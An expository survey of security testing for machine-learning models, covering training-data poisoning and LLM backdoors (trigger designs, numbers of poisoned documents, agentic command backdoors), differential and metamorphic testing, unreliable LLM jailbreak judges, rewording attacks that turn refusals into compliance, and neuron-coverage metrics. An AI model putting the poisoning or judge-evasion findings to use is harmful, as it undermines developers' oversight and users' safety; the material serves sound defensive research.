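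Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day, and tested it on 20,000 from the next day together with 205 malicious ones. They then added manipulated packets to the training set, in steps, until these made up half of it. They compared two settings of a parameter, γ, which controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets:

| | γ = 0.5 (close fit) | γ = 0.01 (smooth fit) |
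|---|---|---|
| No attack | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| About 1% of training packets manipulated | Already below the smooth fit | Almost unchanged |
| More than 30% manipulated | Far below the smooth fit | Begins to decline very slightly |

With a close fit, the detector forms a small region of "normal" around every training packet, including the attacker's, so the later intrusion falls inside one of them. With a smooth fit, a few odd packets have little influence. A designer who considered only performance without an attack would choose γ = 0.5, which is the wrong choice if attackers can contribute even 1% of the training traffic. The test favored the attacker because the attacker's packets had exactly the same byte counts as the intrusions in the test set.

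Unlike the other two tests, this one examines the learning algorithm and its settings, so its result also applies to models the operators later train with them. In an evasion test, the researcher trains a model once and then attacks it with altered inputs. Here, the researcher leaves the test inputs unchanged and trains a new model on a more contaminated set for each point on the curve. This takes a lot of computation, since a curve with ten points needs at least ten training runs, and more if the outcome varies from run to run.

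### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The expense is greatest for large language models. Developers first train these models on large amounts of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), and then on smaller, selected sets (fine-tuning). Anyone who publishes on the web may contribute to the pretraining data. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. But developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share gives the attacker of a large model a very large amount of text.

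In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which describes a test that varied the number of poisoned documents instead. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

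The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, for a total of eight configurations. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each configuration's data and trained every combination three times, which makes 72 models. To measure the attack's success, they compared the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

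The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the largest model's data would have had about 600 times as much text as these 250 documents.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether it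 would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

### Number, share and clean data

Given the study's findings, it is unclear whether the horizontal axis of a security evaluation curve for poisoning should show the attacker's share of the training data, as it did in the intrusion-detection test, or the number of poisoned samples. If the damage depends on the number, a curve plotted by share for a small training set will make a larger one look safer than it is.

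Two later studies of fine-tuning support counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The backdoor, which made an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. It commonly took hold with about 1,000 or more. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an attack that extracts a company's private training data from the finished model. A hundred poisoned samples remained about as effective when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 examples to 10,000.

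*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the opposite for an attack that changes a model's attitude to a chosen subject. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. The studies differ in their models, attacks and data, and nobody has yet determined which difference explains the conflicting results.

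The share of corrupted data also matters when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. The results fitted a power law, Δ ≈ C · εᵃ, with constants C and a that depended on model size and training length. So the attacker's goal affects which quantity a test should plot.

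The figure of 250 documents does not carry over to more complex behaviour either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command after its developer had fine-tuned it on clean data. They trained models of three sizes, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. In the table, a natural trigger occurs in the user's own request, and a planted trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it.

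| Parameters | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues then reduced the share of poisoned data for the largest model with the planted trigger. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the attack's success rate fell to 1.4%. The gibberish backdoor had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. Because all three model sizes had the same amount of training data, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

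It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its poison made models prefer one named thing over another, and the effect was roughly as strong in large pretrained models as in small ones. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies tested different goals, a triggered command and a persistent preference, and both used models far smaller than those that companies deploy.

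Clean data can strengthen a poison, although all these designs assume that it weakens the poison or at worst leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this behavior.

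With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when no lists were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and zero again when all were. A security evaluation curve for this attack would fall and then recover, so a tester who tried only the highest poisoning rate would see no problem.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple model as a possible explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so training can attribute the German to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't contain that task, and the German never appears. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the model predicts that the trained copy shows a fraction

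L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + qC))

of the behaviour, where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and k and a are constants. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, k = 1,500 and a = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The model does not explain why a sufficiently large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data, which also happened in their experiments.

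The effect also occurs outside language models. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, adding 9,000 correctly labelled images to 500 poisoned ones raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. A developer who buys a batch of training examples and checks it by training a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then get a backdoor after mixing the batch with clean data.

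## Deciding whether a test has failed

The poisoning experiments were easy to score because the researchers had chosen the planted behaviour, and anybody can tell German or gibberish from an ordinary English answer. In most security tests, the tester alters a file, photograph or request and then has to decide whether the model's output is wrong, even though nobody has labelled the altered input. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Running one more test takes almost no effort, but working out the correct output can be as hard as the job the program was built to do.

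When there is no written rule for deciding whether a test has failed, testers usually rely on human labels, which are slow to collect. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it, and that running and monitoring large numbers of files in isolation takes substantial resources.

### Keeping the old label

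Robust accuracy relies on the oracle that takes the least effort to apply. An altered input gets the same label as the original as long as the change stays within the perturbation budget. Any other output from the model counts as a failure. A program can apply this rule to millions of altered images without a person checking any of them.

The rule sometimes counts a correct answer as a failure. Adding a short bar to the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7. In the 28-by-28-pixel digit images that researchers commonly use, the bar may take up fewer than 20 of the 784 pixels. If the budget allows 20 changed pixels, a model that correctly reads the new image as a 7 fails the test. In text, inserting one "not" can reverse the right answer.

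The rule also doesn't cover changes outside the budget. Pei and colleagues describe a network that steers a car. It turned left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker copy it turned right, into the guardrail. Darkening a picture changes every pixel, so a strict budget may exclude it, although no driver would steer differently.

Shrinking the budget reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to such bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. That is reasonable for changes nobody would notice. For larger changes, somebody has to look at the images or find another oracle to decide whether the test has failed.

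### Comparing several systems

In differential testing, the tester runs several systems built for the same task on one input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Software testers had already used it on C compilers, PDF viewers and programs that check website certificates. If two compilers translate the same program and the compiled versions behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. The tester can learn this without knowing the correct behavior.

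Pei and colleagues applied the method to neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple units called neurons, each computing a number from the outputs of earlier ones. Their program, DeepXplore, starts from an unlabelled input x that all the networks assign to the same class c, say "car". It picks one network, j, at random, and then changes x to increase the quantity

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x), with the sum over all networks k other than j

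Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum is large when the other networks still classify the image as a car, and subtracting the next term favours images that network j does not classify as a car. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Including it favours images that activate this neuron, which raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight each aim gets.

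DeepXplore computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to the input, changes the input slightly in that direction, and repeats until the networks disagree. This requires white-box access to every network, but no labels. At each step, DeepXplore discards changes that could not occur in practice. For example, it could only add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components, so malicious apps kept working. For the counts in the table, it could only lighten or darken an image as a whole.

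Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks, using 2,000 starting inputs per network.

| Task | Networks | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | Three versions of LeNet | 827 to 1,968 |
| Classifying photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720 to 1,930 |
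| Detecting malicious PDFs | Two, three or four hidden layers | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Three sizes | 2,000 each |

On average, DeepXplore needed less than a second on a laptop to find an input on which the classifiers disagreed. Pei and colleagues call these erroneous behaviours, but they counted disagreements, and no person checked them all. When classifiers give different answers, at most one can be right. The disagreement matters less if the image has become so dark that a person couldn't read it either.

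A disagreement also doesn't reveal which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues assumed that the majority is more likely to be right and used its vote to label new training images. Retraining three digit classifiers with 100 such images improved their accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding random or adversarial images did. In another experiment, they compared a network trained on clean digits with one trained on the same data with 30% of the 9s mislabelled as 1s. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images, but the method requires the defender to already have a network trained on clean data.

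If all the networks make the same mistake, differential testing doesn't detect it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor problem, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the networks they tested were not very independent, since each group of three learned the same task from the same data, and several networks were variants of one design.

If three networks are each wrong on 2% of inputs and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.0008% of inputs. If half of each network's errors instead come from faults in the shared training data, such as wrong labels, all three are wrong together on at least 1% of inputs, more than a thousand times as often.

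The problem is worse when there is an attacker, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Inputs that fool every available model are therefore among the most useful to an attacker, and differential testing cannot detect them. DeepXplore's search even moves away from these inputs, because its objective favors those on which the other networks keep their original answer.

DeepXplore has difficulty finding disagreements between networks that are too similar. When Pei and colleagues used it to compare two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when the training sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. A developer who compares a model with last week's version may therefore see few disagreements even if both versions are bad.

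### Relations that should hold

A tester without the table of postage rates can still check that a program never charges less for a heavier parcel than for a lighter one. This is a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs for two related inputs. If the program violates it, at least one of the two charges is wrong. A program that doubles every correct charge still passes, because the relation only constrains how the charges compare.

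The small-change rule is a crude metamorphic relation that uses the distance between inputs as a substitute for sameness of meaning. When the inputs are programs, testers can do better because they can rewrite a program without changing what it does.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, February 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that uses this property. It works on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a secret string, the flag. Evaluators use these exercises to measure how well language models can hack. Many of them are public, so a model may have seen them in training and might find the flag through memory or a familiar variable name instead of skill.

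Evolve-CTF rewrites an exercise without removing its weakness. It can rename every variable and function, or insert loops and conditional statements that never run, functions that do nothing useful, or misleading comments. It can also pass the result through PyObfuscator, a separate tool that encrypts the text strings and compresses the code. Combinations of these changes give 24 versions of each exercise, including the original. Unlike the small-change rule, which is assumed to hold, this relation is checked by running the exercise's known solution on every new version to confirm that it still works.

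The researchers chose 16 Python exercises that earlier models could solve reliably, and tested 13 configurations of nine models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each attempt could use up to 200,000 tokens. Each configuration attempted each version of each exercise five times, so every row below summarises 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the exercise | Share solved |
|---|---|
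| None | 98.0% |
| New names throughout | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditionals | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| All four insertions, fewer of each | 64.0% |
| New names, then all four insertions | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator | 28.4% |

The result for new names is good evidence that the models did not depend on recognising familiar names. The lower rows are harder to interpret. If the relation were simply that a model that solves the original should solve every version, most attempts on the obfuscated exercises would violate it. But 97.9% of all failures came from the model running out of tokens, and only 1.1% from it submitting three wrong flags. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the code was compressed, made a syntax error in its decompression script, and had used most of its tokens by the time it had a correct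 one.

The rewriting kept the solution the same but made it take more work to reach, and a human player would also have needed longer. Such a failure means only that the model did not finish within 200,000 tokens. Honarvar and colleagues say that some runs might succeed with a larger budget, but they did not test one.

The relation can also be too easy to satisfy. In three of the exercises, a model can get the flag by running the supplied program, sometimes with a given password, and nearly every model solved every version. Because the model doesn't need to read the code, these exercises don't test whether it can handle rewritten code.

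### Asking another model

None of these oracles can decide whether a language model's reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" has no formal definition. In early studies of jailbreaks, researchers searched replies for fixed phrases. They now mostly give the request and the reply to another language model, called a judge, and ask it whether the reply is harmful.

They list three faults of this method. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model under test. The judge may also miss the same harmful replies as the defence. Suppose a judge recognises 80 of 100 harmful replies, and a developer protects a model with an output filter that works the same way. The filter blocks those 80, the judge classes the other 20 as harmless, and the reported attack success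 rate is zero. Differential testing has the same weakness, since comparing two systems' outputs won't reveal a mistake that both make.

Agreement between judges and people varies widely. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled each example with 95% agreement, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. Several open-source judges, including Llama Guard, matched it about 80% of the time. The study still used Llama Guard because it was the least likely to call a harmless reply a jailbreak.

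Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two raters who guess will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore also report a statistic called kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the best judge it tried, the one supplied with a benchmark called HarmBench, agreed with the authors' own labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.638. People can do better if they have a precise criterion. Three annotators working from the written definition in *JailMeter* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 replies.

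*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, and people rated 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance. Four widely used judges did little better than guessing on a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies. The HarmBench judge was right about 45% of the time on one model's replies to undisguised requests, and 58% on another's.

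Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the replies. They sent people only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because checking thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the labellers' time. This removed most of the easy cases, which raise a judge's score. The study therefore shows that a judge's verdict is weak evidence among an attack's apparent successes, where a tester most needs it. It doesn't show that judges are close to chance on all replies, and it can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

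Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attacker who collects 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The Best-of-N attack makes many slightly altered attempts, up to 10,000 in this study. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed.

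Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human raters. A tester who treats agreement among judges as a sign of correctness makes the same assumption that Pei and colleagues made about their networks.

Judges are also sensitive to things that should not matter. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four judges and found that changing only the style of a reply could raise the share of harmful replies they missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges' resistance to deliberate attacks depended heavily on the model and prompt template. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that some of those attacks made judges pass every harmful output as safe.

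The judge's instructions affect the verdict as much as the choice of judge does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each version to the same replies from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from wording alone, and the versions that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" were among the strictest. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest almost regardless of the wording, but the order of the models in the middle changed. Verdicts varied most on requests involving copyright, by 39.6 points, and did not vary at all on those involving harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which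 wording is right.

Giving the judge a more exact definition may not fix this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tried it with 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. A company with unusual rules, such as a security firm that allows its model to discuss malware, therefore can't assume that a judge will apply them.

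Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester concerned with real damage would want to know whether the instructions work, and Rando and colleagues observe that this is also hard for non-experts to judge.

### Testing what the provider has promised

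Language model providers publish claims about how their models behave, and a tester can treat these as the missing specification. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues described a method for doing this, called LEST, in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026). They applied it to the system cards (published safety documentation) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looking at claims about bias and about harmful content, including self-harm and violence.

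The researchers found 56 claims. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model, because most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The researchers then took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and checked by hand which claims each request tested. Twelve of the 29 claims had no matching request. So a benchmark can have a "self-harm" category without testing what a provider says about self-harm.

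The right oracle also depends on the claim. According to one system card, models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A prompt can test this claim, but a harmful reply would confirm it. The researchers judged that compliance with a harmful request would contradict 11 claims, and they had requests for nine of them.

Next they reworded the requests automatically by swapping in synonyms, adding or deleting modifiers, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person" or the reverse, and replacing one social group with another. Automatic checks rejected versions that were ungrammatical or, for most kinds of rewording, too far from the original in meaning. They sent the remaining 1,836 prompts to both models. Under the metamorphic relation, a model that refuses the original should also refuse the reworded version. Three judge models voted on each reply.

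The models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original and complied with the reworded version, about 9% of the roughly 3,400 cases where this was possible. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19, about 0.6% of the possible cases.

Both oracles had made errors. In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer. For 94 of the 135 prompts that kept the intent or were unclear, most of the judges had counted the reply as compliance, but people did not. Replacing one social group with another produced 100 flagged cases, of which only three were confirmed.

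A routine quality check would have missed the scale of the first problem. In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% kept their harmful intent, but among the flagged cases only 28% clearly did. This happens because a well-behaved model answers a prompt that has become harmless, and the test records the answer as a failure. If about one in ten of 3,400 tests is invalid in this way, those roughly 340 tests outnumber all the flagged failures. The rarer real failures are, the larger the share of apparent failures that come from a faulty oracle, so testers need to check the flagged failures as well as a sample of all tests.

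The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims, five about Claude and one about GPT-5.5. That count depends on reading some claims loosely. One of the six, that Claude "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", comes from the system card's report on a question-answering benchmark. The counterexample began as a request for slurs to use against Black people. The reworded version asked which slurs will be used against Asian Americans, and Claude listed some, noting that this might help with education or content moderation. It did the same in four further runs. A reader could reasonably object that the new question has a different purpose, or that the claim covered only the benchmark. The three researchers also agreed only modestly on which claims a harmful reply would contradict, with a kappa of 0.457.

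LEST can find only failures that contradict a provider's claims. All 25 claims identified in GPT-5.5's system card concerned harmful and violent content, so the method could not test that model's handling of self-harm or bias. A provider could improve its result by publishing fewer or vaguer claims. Moshood and colleagues also read only the cases that the judges had flagged, so they would have missed any harmful reply that the judges mistook for a refusal.

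For the three claims without a confirmed counterexample, they report "no counterexample observed" rather than calling the claims verified. This caution is necessary because their program reworded the requests without using the models' replies, whereas an attacker can read each refusal and adjust the next attempt.

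## Measuring whether the tests are thorough

Moshood and colleagues had a list of claims to check their tests against, so they could state exactly what the tests left out. Machine learning models seldom come with such a list. A tester who has tried 10,000 altered inputs knows how many made the model fail, but not whether another 10,000 would reveal anything new. Software testers use adequacy criteria to judge how thorough their tests are, and the most common criterion is code coverage.

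### Lines that no test has run

Code coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests runs, usually counted in lines or in branches (the alternatives at each "if"). It is useful because a test cannot fail because of a bug in a line it never runs. Suppose the postage program has a separate line for parcels over 20 kilograms, and that line is wrong. A thousand tests with lighter parcels will all pass, but a coverage report will show the programmer that none of them ran that line.

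Running the line may not reveal a bug in it. If the line is wrong only for parcels going abroad, a test with a heavy domestic parcel runs it and passes. The test also has to check the result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* cites a study of Java programs in which the tests' effectiveness correlated strongly with the number of assertions, the statements that compare an output with the expected one.

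Large test suites usually have high coverage and find many faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself predicts nothing. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes separated the effects of suite size and coverage in a study of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems, described in *Silent Success* (2026). *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) explains that they planted faults in the programs and measured how well the suites caught them. When they held the number of tests fixed, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection.

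Other studies support coverage more strongly. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) cites one in which coverage predicted fault detection better than the number of tests did. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites another, based on the development history of two large systems, that found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other. The newest evidence, on tests written by language models, comes from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). The correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs stayed below 0.5 across all the models' suites, and was typically below 0.2 among suites from a single model. Coverage may therefore help to identify better test writers, but it is a poor guide to which of one writer's suites is better.

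Measuring coverage is useful for finding code that nobody has tested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would catch a fault.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The program that runs the network typically does the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one photograph can run every line. What changes from one photograph to the next is how strongly each neuron responds. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore in 2017. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

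NC(T, t) = |{n in N : fₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where N is the set of all neurons and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n for input x. Here is the calculation for a network with four neurons and three test inputs, with t = 0.5:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 25% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
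| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% |

Input A activates neuron 1, B adds neuron 2, and C adds nothing. A tester would now look for inputs that activate neurons 3 and 4. But coverage also depends on the threshold the tester chose. The same three inputs give 75% coverage at t = 0.25 and 25% at t = 0.75.

K-multisection coverage is a finer measure. The tester runs the training data through the network, records the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and divides that range into k equal sections. For |N| neurons, coverage is the share of all k·|N| sections that at least one test reaches. If all four neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, there are 16 sections. The tests reach two sections each for neurons 1 and 2 and one each for neurons 3 and 4, so coverage is 6/16, or 37.5%. Boundary coverage instead counts outputs below or above the training range. Each neuron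 has two such regions, so the example has eight, and the three tests reach none of them.

Surprise adequacy measures how far the whole pattern of neuron outputs for an input lies from the patterns the training data produced. This gives every input a number with no fixed maximum. To turn these numbers into coverage, the tester sets a lower and an upper bound and divides the range between them into equal buckets. If the bounds are 0 and 10 and there are ten buckets, tests with surprise values of 1.2, 1.7 and 6.3 fill two of them, so the surprise coverage is 20%.

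Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected to cutting continuous outputs into pieces at all. Their criterion, NLC (for "neural coverage"), takes a whole layer as its unit. For a layer with m neurons it is

NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and the value for the network is the sum over its layers. The covariance of two neurons is large and positive if their outputs rise and fall together, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. A set of tests that makes the neurons respond in more varied ways should therefore score higher. NLC needs no threshold.

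### Where a neuron differs from a line of code

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy with code, and the analogy has several premises that can fail separately.

Yuan and colleagues point out that a neuron the criterion counts as inactive can still affect the output, unlike a line of code that doesn't run. Neuron 4 in the example never exceeds 0.5, but it passes 0.3 or 0.4 on to the next layer, where a large weight could make it affect the output more than neuron 1 does.

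A line of code also either runs or does not, whereas the tester has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. The example shows how much the measured coverage depends on that threshold. Dividing a neuron's output range into sections makes the measure finer, but the tester still has to choose the number of sections.

Counting the lines of code that tests run makes sense if each line does a separate job. Yuan and colleagues argue that neurons in a layer process features jointly, and that their outputs are often correlated. Neural networks differ from code only in degree here, since the statements inside an "if" block also run together.

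The most important premise for security is that a fault has a location. If the line for heavy parcels is wrong, only tests that reach it can fail, so reaching new lines gives a tester new chances to find bugs. A classifier's mistake usually has no single location. An altered stop sign can activate exactly the same neurons as the original, at slightly different strengths, and still be misclassified. The successful attack would then add nothing to neuron coverage and would count as a redundant test. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria distinguish.

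Coverage is also useful in code because the last few per cent are hard to reach, and the code that hasn't been run shows testers where to look. In neural networks, a modest set of ordinary inputs can reach full coverage. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,000 ordinary texts activated every neuron of BERT, a language model from 2018, at a threshold of 0.25, so a tester who stopped at 100% would not have tried any attacks.

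A programmer can fix the line that causes a bug, but a developer who finds a misclassified image usually retrains the model with it. Dong and colleagues observe that the result may be a rather different model, with no guarantee that it is more robust.

A measure can still be useful even if the argument behind it is bad. Researchers can find out whether neuron coverage is useful by comparing it with something testers care about.

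### Coverage and robustness

Dong and colleagues compared it with robustness. They trained 25 image classifiers on two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it on the adversarial examples from each method, which gave them 100 models. The experiment took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors.

For every model they calculated several kinds of coverage on the ordinary test images, along with measures of robustness. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an input that can cause an error. They then computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

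The correlation (τ) between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, so models in which the test images activated more neurons were, if anything, slightly less robust. Only one coverage criterion correlated positively with robustness, weakly and only on the photographs.

This is good evidence against reading high coverage as a sign of a robust model. It is weaker evidence about whether coverage can identify a good set of tests, because all models trained on the same dataset were tested on the same images. In a more direct test of that question, Dong and colleagues added each set of adversarial examples to the tests, recorded how much coverage rose, and compared the rise with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except one, which counts the most active neurons in each layer. That correlation was negative and again appeared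 only on the photographs. Some results differed between families of models, so they may not hold for every design.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether coverage helps with retraining. They altered training images, kept those that the current model got wrong, and separated those that raised coverage from those that did not. If coverage identifies better tests, retraining on the images that raised it should produce better models. They found no significant difference on 11 measures of quality. The lowest p-value was 0.079, not far above the usual limit of 0.05, so a small benefit remains possible. But the result does not justify the time it takes to calculate coverage.

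### Coverage and variety

Coverage might still distinguish a varied set of tests from a repetitive one. Yuan and colleagues checked this with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared 17,500 real reviews with sets made by repeatedly shuffling the words of only 100 reviews. The table shows how much coverage each set added to that of the training data.

| Criterion | 17,500 real reviews | 17,500 shuffled copies | 175,000 shuffled copies |
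|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | 2.19% | 1.00% | 2.55% |
| K-multisection (k = 100) | 1.92% | 2.99% | 5.31% |
| NLC | 1,279.81 | 11.01 | 132.99 |

A tester could outscore the real reviews on either of the older criteria in the table by shuffling 100 of those reviews enough times, but the real reviews scored far higher on NLC.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) is a critical review of NLC. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote it, had helped to invent surprise adequacy, one of the criteria that NLC was supposed to improve on. Its main objection is that adding a test can lower the score. Suppose two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set contains everything the smaller one did.

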